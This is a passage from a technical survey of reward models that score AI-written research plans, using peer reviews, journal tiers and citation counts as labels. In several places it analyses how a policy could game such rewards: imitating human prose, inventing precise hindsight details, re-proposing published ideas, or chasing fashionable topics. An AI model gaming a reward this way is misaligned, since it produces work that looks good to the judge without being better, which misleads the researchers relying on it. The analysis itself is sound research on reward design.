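The seed set can also introduce bias. For example, 12 of the 100 pairs might compare a plan based on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) with one that isn't. Even if experts had no general preference between the two kinds, a split of 9 to 3 or wider would occur by chance about 15% of the time. With ten such attributes, at least one would probably split this unevenly. If one person supplies many of the labels, their taste can have the same effect.

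If the judge's prompt includes the seed pairs as examples, the judge may apply the accidental pattern to about 240 of the machine-labelled pairs. Baig and colleagues saw models learn crude rules like this from researchers' scores. Dividing the seed labelling among several experts reduces the effect of any one person's taste, but only adding more pairs makes accidental patterns less likely.

### When the reward learns who wrote the plan

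Counting plans from published papers as winners and model-written plans as losers is the easiest way to get thousands of pairs with a known order, but a reward model trained on these pairs learns little about research. It can order almost all of them correctly by detecting model-written prose, which is much easier than judging a method. Once it identifies the model-written plan with 99% confidence, further training barely changes its scores.

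Ordinary validation would not reveal the problem, because the reward model would score close to 100% on held-out pairs built the same way. During reinforcement learning, however, a model writes every plan in the group. The reward may then favour the plans that look least like model output, and the policy would learn to copy the surface features of human writing.

The assumed order may also be wrong, since the researchers in Baig and colleagues' side experiment showed no consistent preference for human proposals. When pairs come from a strong and a weak model, the reward model can likewise learn to recognise the strong model's style. It may also use length as a shortcut, since the better answer was usually the longer one in the question-answering pairs that Shen and colleagues built.

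Degrading a human-written plan is safer than comparing it with an unrelated model-written one, because the two versions share most of their content. Shen and colleagues tried a variant in which a reference answer was preferred over a copy that a model had degraded. For summaries, where people had written the references, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.3%. The test pairs contained only machine-written summaries, so the reward model had evidently learned more than how to tell human writing from machine writing. But it had also trained on ordinary labelled pairs, which would have limited the damage from any such shortcut.

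To remove more of the traces, a project can have the same model rewrite the good version without changing its content, so that both versions are in the model's words. It can also include pairs in which a weak human plan loses to a better model-written one. Either way, it should test the reward model on expert-labelled pairs in which the policy wrote both plans for the same goal. The reward model has learned to recognise authors if it scores 95% on pairs whose plans have different authors but only 52% on these.

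## Peer reviews and publication records as labels

Expert judgements of research in general are far easier to find than expert judgements of a new system's own plans. One public set of ICLR submissions with their ratings has 24,445 entries. If each submission got three reviews that took three hours each, the set represents about 220,000 hours of expert work, compared with 90 hours for TASTE. These proxy labels cost almost nothing to collect, but they describe finished papers, and reviewers and editors made them for other purposes.

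### How a review becomes a label

Xin and colleagues built 8,697 of their training pairs from reviews, in five steps:

1. They collected submissions to ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, along with the reviews and final decisions.
2. A language model reduced each paper to a title, research question, motivation, method and experiment plan. It left out the results and wrote the plan as something the study "would" do.
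3. In half of the pairs, the model also replaced the names of new methods with plain descriptions, and a program checked that no original name remained. A judge that recognised a famous method could otherwise just remember that it had worked.
4. They paired an accepted submission with a rejected one from the same conference and research area, and counted the accepted one as the winner. Pairing within a conference matters because a rating of 6 may not mean the same thing in different years.
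5. They took the test pairs from later conferences than the training pairs, so that training could not reveal the outcomes.

The label reflects the whole paper, but the reward model's input is only the idea. To test how much this matters, the team had people choose the best idea in 200 test cases without seeing the papers. Their choices matched the papers' outcomes 84.5% of the time. However, the benchmark requires a clear gap in review scores or citations. The review-based training pairs had no such requirement, so the training labels are probably noisier than the benchmark's.

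Removing the results is hard. In one of the published examples, the motivation for an idea about diffusion language models includes the claim that one can prove a flaw in the usual training objective, which looks like one of the paper's own findings. A reward model trained on such texts can learn to give higher scores to ideas that come with evidence of success, which a new plan can't honestly include.

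### A reward model trained on ICLR ratings

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaResearch*, used a simpler method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to read an abstract and write the average rating that reviewers gave the paper. The training data were the 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024, and the test was 100 submissions to ICLR 2025. They counted a rating above 5.5 as good and asked how often each judge got this right:

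| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 72% |
| Three researchers with reviewing experience | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 53% |
| The same 7B model before training | 37% |

With 100 papers, the 72% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the lead over the researchers could be due to chance, though the lead over GPT-5 probably isn't.

The untrained model's 37% is too low to be random guessing. One explanation is that it approved nearly every paper and only about 37 of the 100 were above the threshold. Rejecting every paper would then have scored 63%, and the trained model's 72% would be nine points above that baseline instead of 22 points above chance. Yu and colleagues do not report how many papers were above the threshold. Abstracts also usually mention results, so part of the 72% may come from reading that an experiment worked.

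The team used the reward model to filter ideas in a search for better algorithms. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed an idea, and the reward model scored it. If the score was high enough, o4-mini wrote a program, and the system ran it and measured the result. The filter discarded 30–40% of ideas. One problem was to fit 32 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The system reached a sum of 2.939, compared with 2.936 for the best human result and 2.937 for AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind.

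It isn't clear that the filter deserves any credit for this. In a test on circle packing, the reward model scored 151 ideas below the threshold, and 108 of them (71.5%) failed when the system ran them. Yu and colleagues present this as 71.5% accuracy. But they also report that only 28.9% of executions on this problem succeeded, which means that 71.1% of the ideas that passed the filter failed too. On these figures, the filter did no better than discarding ideas at random. (If the 28.9% is a share of all ideas, including the discarded ones, then 41–48% of those that passed succeeded, and the filter did help.)

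CycleReviewer (Weng and colleagues, 2025) and DeepReviewer (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) are earlier models trained to review papers. Given only the ideas, CycleReviewer picked the accepted submission in 51.7% of Xin and colleagues' pairs, and DeepReviewer did so in 58.1%.

### Journal tiers in eight social sciences

Most journals keep their reviews private, but anyone can see where an article appeared. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the journal as the label. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, the top tier has six journals, including *Academy of Management Journal*, and the bottom tier has five, including *Journal of Managerial Psychology*.

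A language model then turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that covered the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution. It was instructed to leave out results, authors and journal, and not to improve weak framing. Some results got through here too. A pitch about job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs ends by mentioning a mismatch between the value of gaming skills and "actual hiring biases", which reveals the study's finding.

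For each field, the team fine-tuned three inexpensive models to read a pitch and name its tier in one word. The test articles all appeared after June 2025 and were split equally among the four tiers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Field | Training pitches | Best fine-tuned model | Best untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
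| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

All 24 fine-tuned models beat their untuned versions, by 35 percentage points on average. Training for all eight fields took 72 hours on an A100 GPU and cost about $80 in OpenAI fees.

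In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches. Individually they were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches that had a clear winner. Eleven frontier models from March 2026 averaged 31.1%, and the best fine-tuned model, with only 4 billion parameters, reached 59.2%.

These numbers make the experts and the frontier models look worse than they are. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples showing the boundaries between tiers, while the other judges had to guess them. A judge who ranks every pitch correctly but sets the threshold for "strong" a little higher will get many labels wrong. Six of the eleven frontier models never used the lowest label. The experts barely agreed on exact labels but agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

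A second test avoids this problem. Gong and colleagues showed models 300 pairs of management pitches from different tiers and asked which pitch in each pair was better. Half the pairs came from neighbouring tiers.

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 got only 31% of the four-way labels right, but it put almost 79% of the pairs in the right order. A reward for GRPO has to put outputs in the right order, so the pairwise result is more relevant. Fine-tuning still removed about a third of GPT-4.1's errors, though the model already had some use as a judge before that. The team did not give the experts the pairwise test.

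### Using the model's confidence

A judge that answers with one of four words will often produce ties within a group. The fine-tuned models also assign each label a probability, so a project could use the expected tier as the reward:

$$r = 3\,p_{\text{exceptional}} + 2\,p_{\text{strong}} + p_{\text{fair}}$$

Suppose the probabilities for plan A, from exceptional to limited, are 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, and those for plan B are 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. Both plans get the label "strong", but A scores 1.6 and B scores 2.05.

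This only makes sense if the probabilities are informative, and for published work they are. All 24 models were more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong. On the tenth of the pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across all fields and models, though in management a tenth is only 12 pitches.

The most accurate of the tuned management models was also the worst calibrated. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 36 points on average. For an untuned GPT-5.5, the difference was 63 points. Its accuracy was 32%, so it was nearly certain of almost every answer. The experts were barely more confident when they were right (an average of 3.58 on a five-point scale) than when they were wrong (3.46).

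### Direct labels against written reasoning

Gong and colleagues also tried to train the judge itself with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a tier. It got a reward of 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, but 0 for any other tier or if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its final answer. This judge reached 40.3% in management, compared with 55.0–59.2% for the models trained to give the label directly. The reinforcement learning also took most of a week on eight GPUs, while fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one.

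Their explanation is that taste is largely tacit, so a model can learn it from examples but loses some of it when it has to reason explicitly before judging. In line with this, extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, which got 31.2% of labels right with it and 32.3% without.

The reward could also have caused the poor result, because it favours safe answers. A judge that cannot tell which tier is right has an expected reward of 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.40 if it answers "strong", but only 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.325 if it answers "exceptional". Training therefore pushes an unsure judge towards the middle tiers, although the test gives no partial credit. The comparison is weak evidence against reasoning judges in general, since it covers only one field and one reward design, and more reasoning did help Claude Fable 5 on TASTE.

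### More data or more recent data

The study has no learning curve, and comparing fields can't substitute for one. Across fields, the number of training pitches is almost unrelated to accuracy. Psychology had the highest accuracy with 2,476 pitches, while business and finance had the second lowest with 4,550.

The closest thing to a learning curve is a comparison between two versions of a management model. The version trained on 3,368 pitches from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, and the version trained on 4,479 recent pitches scored 58.3%. The older set is a quarter smaller, but the dates probably matter more, because the model trained on it gave the top label about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards. A project that relies on such records would have to retrain its reward model every few years.

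### Quality, topic and prestige

Individual reviewers' judgements are close to random, but a model trained on the resulting publication records can be right 85.5% of the time. Gong and colleagues argue that these records are much more reliable than any one reviewer because institutions average thousands of noisy judgements.

This is true of the record as a whole, because noise averages out over thousands of articles. But the test is to predict the tier of a single article, which depended on a few reviewers and an editor. If their decision was mostly noise, no amount of training would let a model predict it. Two NeurIPS committees that read whole papers would order a random pair the same way only about 70% of the time. If 150 words are enough to identify the correct tier out of four 85.5% of the time, the tiers probably differ in large part by something other than the reviewers' verdict.

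Topic is the most likely candidate, because authors choose where to submit and many journals cover a single subject. In psychology, *Journal of Environmental Psychology* is in the strong tier, *Journal of Happiness Studies* in the fair tier and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* in the limited tier. The exceptional tier includes two journals that mainly publish reviews of earlier research. In sociology, two journals in the lowest tier are about tourism. A model could get many of these tiers right without judging quality.

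The errors in economics are further evidence of this. When the best economics model answered "fair", it was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for "exceptional". On a scale of quality, middle tiers such as "fair" should be the hardest, because a paper there can be mistaken for one above or below. The fair tier has only seven journals, including ones for health economics, population economics, economic history and emerging markets.

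Gong and colleagues reply that untuned models were surely trained on text about journal rankings, so they would do better than chance if surface cues were enough. That doesn't follow, because the instructions asked about the quality of the contribution and gave the models no reason to associate happiness research with the label "fair". When the team named the journals in the instructions, the untuned models did start matching pitches to journals by topic and style, so the team left those results out of the main comparison. Even then, the untuned models did worse than the fine-tuned ones.

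The models' training carried over only weakly to other fields, which suggests that they learned little about research quality in general. Four models trained on management averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% on the other seven fields, not much better than frontier models with no training on tiers.

Topic can't fully explain the models' scores, because they still reached 55–59% on the management journals, which overlap more in subject. Shortening the pitches to about 50 words, which keeps the research question but removes much of the theory and framing, lowered GPT-4.1-nano's score from 57.5% to 33.3%. A model that relied on topic alone would have lost less. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The signal is probably a mixture of topic, framing and some real quality, in proportions that vary by field. Even the quality part may be biased, because reviewers tend to prefer incremental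 work to novel work.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. If the policy may choose its own subject, training could just move it towards the subjects of top journals. If every plan in a group answers the same research question, topic is nearly constant and GRPO cancels out its effect on the reward. The reward then depends on whatever else the reward model learned, and its accuracy within a group could be far below 85%. Xin and colleagues' method of pairing submissions from the same research area reduces the problem, because it gives the reward model less opportunity to predict the better submission from its topic.

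### Why papers are a poor match for a policy's first plans

Even the lowest of the four journal tiers contains only published articles. An untrained policy will write plans that no journal would publish, and the reward model's training data contains nothing like them. Conference records are better in this respect because they include rejected submissions. But those are also finished papers, whose authors believed in the idea enough to run the experiments and write them up, so the records still leave out ideas that someone dropped after a week.

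Such labels therefore teach least about the most basic requirements. A reward model learns that a feature matters from pairs in which only one side has it. If a share q of submissions compare their method with a baseline, the share of random pairs that differ in this respect is

$$2q(1-q)$$

If q is 99%, about 170 of the 8,697 review-based pairs would differ, and if q is 99.9%, only about 17 would. Since reviewers often disagree, a reward model would learn almost nothing from 17 pairs. Its reward would hardly correct a policy that omits the baseline in a third of its plans.

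Ideas taken from papers also contain hindsight. One of the idea summaries in Xin and colleagues' benchmark, about reinforcement learning for very small language models, specifies a warm-up of 50 steps and a memory of 100 responses per question. People usually settle on such numbers after trying several. A new plan can include invented numbers that look just as precise, and a reward model trained on papers is unlikely to penalize them.

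The filter in *AlphaResearch* shows this mismatch. It was trained on abstracts of machine-learning papers but had to screen a language model's ideas for mathematical puzzles. It passed 60–70% of the ideas, and on circle packing most of those that passed probably failed. CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer had similar trouble with model-written text. In pairs of one human idea and one model idea, each agreed with the experts' choice only 52% of the time, though the test had just 50 pairs.

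A project can easily close part of the gap by passing the policy's plans through the same model that summarised the papers, so that the reward model always reads the same format and style. This doesn't fix missing baselines or invented numbers. For those, the project can first screen the plans with a prompted judge, then use the reward model to compare only the ones that pass. On SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 was good at catching gross errors, which published papers rarely contain.

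## Citations as labels, and mixing several signals

Citation counts measure how many later papers referred to a paper, rather than what a few reviewers thought of it before publication. They exist for millions of papers in every field, so they can supply far more labels than reviews can, but they also reflect fashion and fame. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train a judge, then used the judge to train a policy.

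### A judge trained on 720,341 pairs

The team started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would keep a pair with 30 and 20 citations but not one with 100 and 80. The filter left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics and 10% in computer science.

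The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The team trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts at each pair and a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Citation counts give every pair a checkable answer, so this stage resembles training on mathematics problems.

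The main test had 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps. The two papers' counts differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. The judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right paper in both presentation orders. Under this rule, flipping a coin scores 25% on average, and always picking the first paper scores 0%.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
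| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | not trained |

The smallest model's 5.3% means its answer usually depended on the order of the papers, so much of its gain came from losing that position bias. The largest models gained less, and GPT-5.4, without any training on citations, did about as well as they did. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of points.

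The two Qwen3 judges did just as well on papers from 2025, scoring 80.9% and 83.1%. On papers published after the underlying models came out, whose outcomes could not have been in those models' training data, they scored 80.4% and 81.4%. They also picked the ICLR submission with the higher review score in 79.4% and 88.5% of pairs.

Transfer between fields was weaker. A 4B judge trained only on computer science reached 60.6% on physics, compared with 74.1% for the one whose training included physics. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, a field missing from the training data, the two main judges scored 56.3% and 70.6%, only 3 and 6 points more than before training.

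### Whether the judge rewards popularity

A competent paper on a popular topic can get more citations than an excellent one on a less popular topic, and having a well-known author also raises citations. Tong and colleagues tested whether their judges had learned only these cues. They built 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer science professor and 245 pairs whose abstracts were similar in content. Training raised the Qwen3 judges' accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so fame and broad topic cannot account for everything the judges learned. The gains on the main test were larger, at 19 and 13 points, which suggests that such cues accounted for some of the improvement there.

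The judge's reasoning also refers to topic. In one published example, it correctly predicts that a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm will get more citations than one on generating training data. One of its reasons is that optimisation algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change frequently. This reasoning is sensible for predicting citations, but as a reward it would push a policy towards proposing optimisation algorithms.

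Xin and colleagues have some evidence that citations also reflect the quality of ideas. When two AI researchers judged ideas without seeing the papers, they picked the idea from the more cited paper in 84% of 50 citation pairs and the idea from the accepted paper in 88% of 50 review pairs. These figures are surprisingly high, given how often NeurIPS committees disagreed about full papers. The pairs had clear gaps, which made them easier to judge, and the researchers may also have recognised some well-known ideas.

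### Rewarding ideas by tournament

Tong and colleagues trained a policy on 4,000 highly cited 2025 papers. Given each paper's title and abstract, the policy wrote eight ideas for a follow-up, each as a title and abstract. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

The tournament averages out some of the judge's random errors. If a judge picks the better idea 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the best of the eight ideas gets a reward of 0.6 on average, with a typical error of 0.19, and the worst gets 0.4. At 80% accuracy, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, with a typical error of 0.15. The tournament does not correct a consistent preference, such as one for fashionable topics.

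The team trained a 30B policy with the 4B citation judge, and then again with the same 4B model as it was before it learned from citations. The difference between the two runs is the best available evidence of what the labels were worth. Three stronger models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on whether the trained policy's idea or the original policy's idea was better:

| Judge used for the reward | Wins, papers from the training period | Wins, later papers |
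|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Each figure covers 200 papers, and the trained judge's advantage is too large to be chance when the two sets are combined. However, the untrained judge produced most of the improvement without any labels. A policy unchanged by training would have a win rate of 50%. Training with the untrained judge raised that by 23 points on the first set and 20.5 on the second, compared with 31.5 and 33 for the trained judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these win rates imply that the policy trained with the trained judge would beat the one trained with the untrained judge about 62% of the time on the first set and 67% on the second.

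All of these figures come from model judges, and the panel, like the citation judge, predicted which paper would have more citations. A policy trained to score well with one citation predictor also scored well with three others. The panel was right on 84.4% of the team's citation pairs, but those were real papers with wide gaps in citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no researcher compared the ideas and nobody carried them out.

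The 30B policy also improved against the ideas of the three panel models. Its average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, with final rates of 61% against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43% against Gemini 3 Pro. Any preference the panel had for its own members' ideas would have lowered these rates.

### Fixing the research goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that a judge trained on pairs of papers with different goals can rely on popular topics or on how the abstracts phrase their results. They had a language model extract the research goal and idea, without the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more.

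Their 8B reward model, trained on about 35,000 of these papers, picked the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. After they trained a policy on the reward model's predictions, model judges rated 51.7% of the policy's ideas as impactful, up from 30.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the ideas from real papers lowered the share to 26.6%, much as fine-tuning on reference solutions had hurt Goel and colleagues' model.

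This only partly solves the problem. Each paper supplies a single idea for its own goal, so the reward model rarely if ever learns from two ideas for the same goal. It may be able to predict the citation class fairly well from the goal alone. In GRPO, every idea in a group has the same goal, so the part of the score that comes from the goal cancels out. The reward's usefulness then depends on how well the model can tell the ideas apart, which the 48.0% doesn't measure. The reward also has only five possible values and each group has only four ideas, so all the ideas in a group can easily get the same reward.

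### Mixing reviews, citations and synthetic pairs

Xin and colleagues trained their reward model, IdeaReward, on three kinds of label at once: 8,697 pairs from peer reviews, 5,487 citation pairs and 5,486 synthetic pairs. They matched the citation pairs more closely than Tong's team did. Both papers in a pair came from the same arXiv category and the same three-month window, and their texts had to be very similar, as measured by a separate model.

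The synthetic pairs cover several kinds of contrast:

| How the team made the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol picked the winner | 1,736 |
| A model wrote the losing idea to be weak in novelty, feasibility, significance or clarity | 1,272 |
| A stronger model's idea beats a weaker model's | 1,271 |
| An idea from a paper beats a model's idea | 826 |
| Different models rewrote both ideas in a labelled pair, and the label stayed the same | 381 |

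In a fifth of the synthetic pairs, the team also varied length and writing style, so that these would be less useful as clues.

Mixing labels weakens any bias that only one source has. Suppose that when only one idea in a pair is on a fashionable topic, that idea wins 70% of the time in the citation labels and half the time in the other two sources. A reward model trained on citations alone would learn to give fashionable ideas a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If such pairs are equally common in all three sources, fashionable ideas win 55.6% of them in the mixture, and the bonus falls to 0.22. Mixing also dilutes anything valuable that only citations measure, and it doesn't reduce biases that the sources share, such as a preference for ideas with the details of a finished paper.

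IdeaReward gives each idea its own score, and the team trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on two 8B models. Their benchmark has 3,056 items, of which 1,865 come from reviews, 1,091 from citations and 100 from experts who compared ideas directly. Half of the expert pairs set a human idea against a model's, and half set two models' ideas against each other. Pairwise accuracy was:

| Judge | Reviews | Citations | Human vs model | Model vs model |
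|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general reward models | 48–52% | 44–51% | 8–41% | 43–78% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% | 91% |
| Tong and colleagues' judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% | 52% |
| IdeaReward (Qwen3-8B) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% | 94% |

The best of the 23 other judges reached 62.8% on reviews and 60.6% on citations, so IdeaReward led by 5 and 12 points. It also has an advantage in GRPO because it rarely gives two ideas the same score. Exact ties made up about 1% or less of its comparisons, while prompted judges that scored in whole numbers often tied on more than 40%.

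It isn't clear how much of the lead comes from mixing, because the team did not train a version on each source alone. Tong's judge was trained on 131 times as many citation pairs as IdeaReward, yet IdeaReward was 12 points more accurate on the citation test. One likely reason is that IdeaReward's training pairs used the same kind of summary as the test pairs and were matched about as closely. A project with a limited budget might therefore gain more from a few thousand pairs that resemble its policy's outputs than from hundreds of thousands that don't.

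### How the same judge scored 80% and then 52%

In Tong's own tests, the judges scored around 80% on both citations and review scores. In Xin's benchmark, the citation judge scored 60.6% and 51.6%. Both sets of figures can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

The citation gap explains little of the difference between the two tests' results, because in both the winner had at least about 30 citations and at least twice as many as the loser. Tong's pairs only had to share a subcategory, which can cover a very wide range of topics, while Xin's also had to be close in content. A judge that relies partly on topic will do worse when both papers are on the same topic.

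The texts also differ. Tong's judge was trained on abstracts, which usually describe results and often name the method, but Xin's test gave it a summary of the idea without the results. A new idea has no results yet, so this is a fairer test of a reward for research plans. Part of the drop may come from the change in format.

General models offer a rough check because they weren't trained on either format. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on Tong's main test, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored only 58.8% on Xin's citation pairs. The instructions also differed, since GPT-5.5 had to rate the overall quality of one idea at a time. Even so, the drop of about 23 points suggests that Xin's pairs are much harder, and that the citation judge's result wasn't due to a flaw specific to that judge. The citation judge was still the best of the 23 other judges on those pairs.

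The explanation is different for review scores. Tong and colleagues used only submissions from the top and bottom tenth of each year, and dropped those on which reviewers disagreed most. The median gap in scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Xin and colleagues compared accepted papers with rejected ones and required a gap of only half a point. Training on citations helps the judge recognise a terrible submission, but does not help it predict an ordinary acceptance decision. GPT-5.5 predicted those decisions better than the judge did.

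Accounting for how each team scored order swaps makes the discrepancy larger. Tong's team gave credit only when the judge was right in both orders, while Xin's team appears to have asked the judge once per pair and counted a tie as half. Xin's 51.6% would have been lower under the stricter rule.

The most worrying figure for training a policy is the 52% on pairs of model-written ideas, because the judge has to compare such ideas during reinforcement learning. The sample is only 50 pairs, so the true figure could be between 38% and 66%, but several prompted models scored above 80% on the same pairs. This seems at odds with the policy experiment, where the citation judge was a better reward than its untrained version. However, the panel in that experiment predicted citations, whereas Xin's experts chose the better idea. The citation judge may have made the policy's ideas look more citable without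 making them ones the experts would consider better.

### What 98% on human against model ideas means

IdeaReward matched the experts' choice in 98% of pairs with one human and one model idea, and the version built on Llama matched it in all 50. The general reward models favoured model-written text and were mostly wrong on these pairs, so the experts must have preferred the human idea in most of them. A reward model that simply ranked the human idea higher every time would also have scored very well.

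Xin and colleagues tested this objection in two ways. First, they tried three crude rules: prefer the longer idea, the one that mentions more datasets, or the one that mentions more baselines. None scored more than 57% on the review and citation pairs, and the best scored 69% on the expert pairs. Second, they built 60 pairs, each with a good model idea and a weak human one taken from an uncited paper or a firmly rejected submission. Always preferring the human idea would have scored 0%, while the two versions of IdeaReward scored 72% and 77%.

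IdeaReward therefore does more than detect whether a human or a model wrote an idea. But its accuracy was near-perfect on the set where the human idea was usually better, and only about three in four on the set where the model's idea was usually better. The second set may be harder, but IdeaReward would also show this pattern if it scored human ideas too highly.

Such a bonus would have little to do with human prose, because a language model had rewritten every human idea into the standard format. The difference is more likely to be in the details. One human idea in the benchmark, about training reward models to reason, specifies a public dataset with one part removed because of "spurious correlations". Summaries of finished projects often include this kind of hindsight. The competing model idea proposes a "Criteria Discovery Head" and a "Logical Consistency Loss", with much less detail about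 how to train them. The human idea may well be better, but a policy trained against IdeaReward could learn to invent such details. The team has not tried training one.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, tried to remove the influence of style during training. Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language, without promotional wording or unsupported certainty. A separate quality judge took points off for invented claims, lack of novelty and other flaws. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose ratings had trained the reward model, compared the resulting policy's ideas with those of two other policies, one trained without the rewriting and one without the quality judge. It preferred the full version in 45 of 76 comparisons with the first, which could be chance, and in 69 of 76 with the second. Separate checks for known flaws may therefore matter more than removing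 style, though GPT-5.6 Terra was the only evaluator.

A reward model cannot learn to catch copying from labels that come from papers. The winning idea in every citation pair has already been published, so a policy could earn a high reward by proposing it again. Xin and colleagues showed 50 published ideas to four other evaluators, three of which could look up existing papers. The best of the four rated 42% of the ideas as novel. Another found the original paper for 80% of the ideas but still rated all 50 as novel.

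### Choosing between ideas from one model

Most of the benchmark's pairs are unlike a GRPO group. Even when both ideas in a pair are model-written, they often come from different models, so a reward model can do well by recognising the stronger model. IdeaReward was trained to do this on 1,271 pairs.

A trial on 60 topics came closer. For each topic, a single model wrote seven ideas, and IdeaReward and three other judges each picked the best. Two AI researchers, one with more than three years of experience and the other with more than one, compared the picks without counting cases where they were the same or equally good:

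| IdeaReward's pick against that of | Wins | Losses | Ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B, a general reward model | 31 | 7 | 22 | 0.0001 |
| GLM-5.2, prompted | 22 | 10 | 28 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 19 | 11 | 30 | 0.20 |

IdeaReward was clearly better than a general reward model and probably somewhat better than a prompted frontier model. The experts preferred its pick to GPT-5.5's on only eight more topics than the reverse, which could easily be luck. A project could therefore start with a prompted frontier model and lose little quality, although an 8B reward model is much cheaper to run on every output.

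Labels from a whole community also miss the differences between researchers. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the choices of seven quantum researchers from 15 comparisons by each. Starting from Tong's citation judge led to a score of 0.644, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.583 for a general judge and 0.667 for a rubric-based judge of research proposals. With only ten test pairs per researcher, the citation judge and the rubric-based one were practically equal. Some researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single reward could have matched them all.

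Gu and colleagues collected labels directly instead. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 model-written ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. Reward models trained on one researcher's ratings correctly ordered 77% or 80% of that researcher's unseen pairs, depending on the researcher, and about 75% of the other researcher's pairs. Reward models trained on ratings by language models correctly ordered only 46% to 67% of the researchers' pairs. Five different models had written the ideas, so recognising which model wrote an idea may again have helped the reward models, but at least both ideas in each pair answered the same request. If each rating took six minutes, the time a TASTE researcher spent on each proposal, 2,000 ratings would take 200 hours.

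## How reward-model accuracy grows with the amount of data

With 2,000 ratings from one researcher, Gu and colleagues' reward models correctly ordered about four in five of that researcher's unseen pairs. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labels, would show whether 500 ratings would have been nearly as good, or 10,000 much better. Nobody seems to have published one for expert labels of research plans. Most measured curves come from chat and summarisation, where labels are cheap, so a project has to combine them with some theory to guess how accurate a model its own labels will produce.

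### The early curves, from 2020 to 2023

Stiennon and colleagues made the first well-known measurement, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

When each doubling of the data adds the same accuracy, each gain takes twice as many new labels as the one before. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons takes 8,000 new labels, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 takes 32,000 for the same 1.1 points. On TASTE, where a pair took just under an hour, one person working full time would need about 16 years to produce 32,000 labels.

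Two years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to Anthropic's chat data. Their reward models had up to 52 billion parameters and predicted which of two answers a crowdworker would find more helpful:

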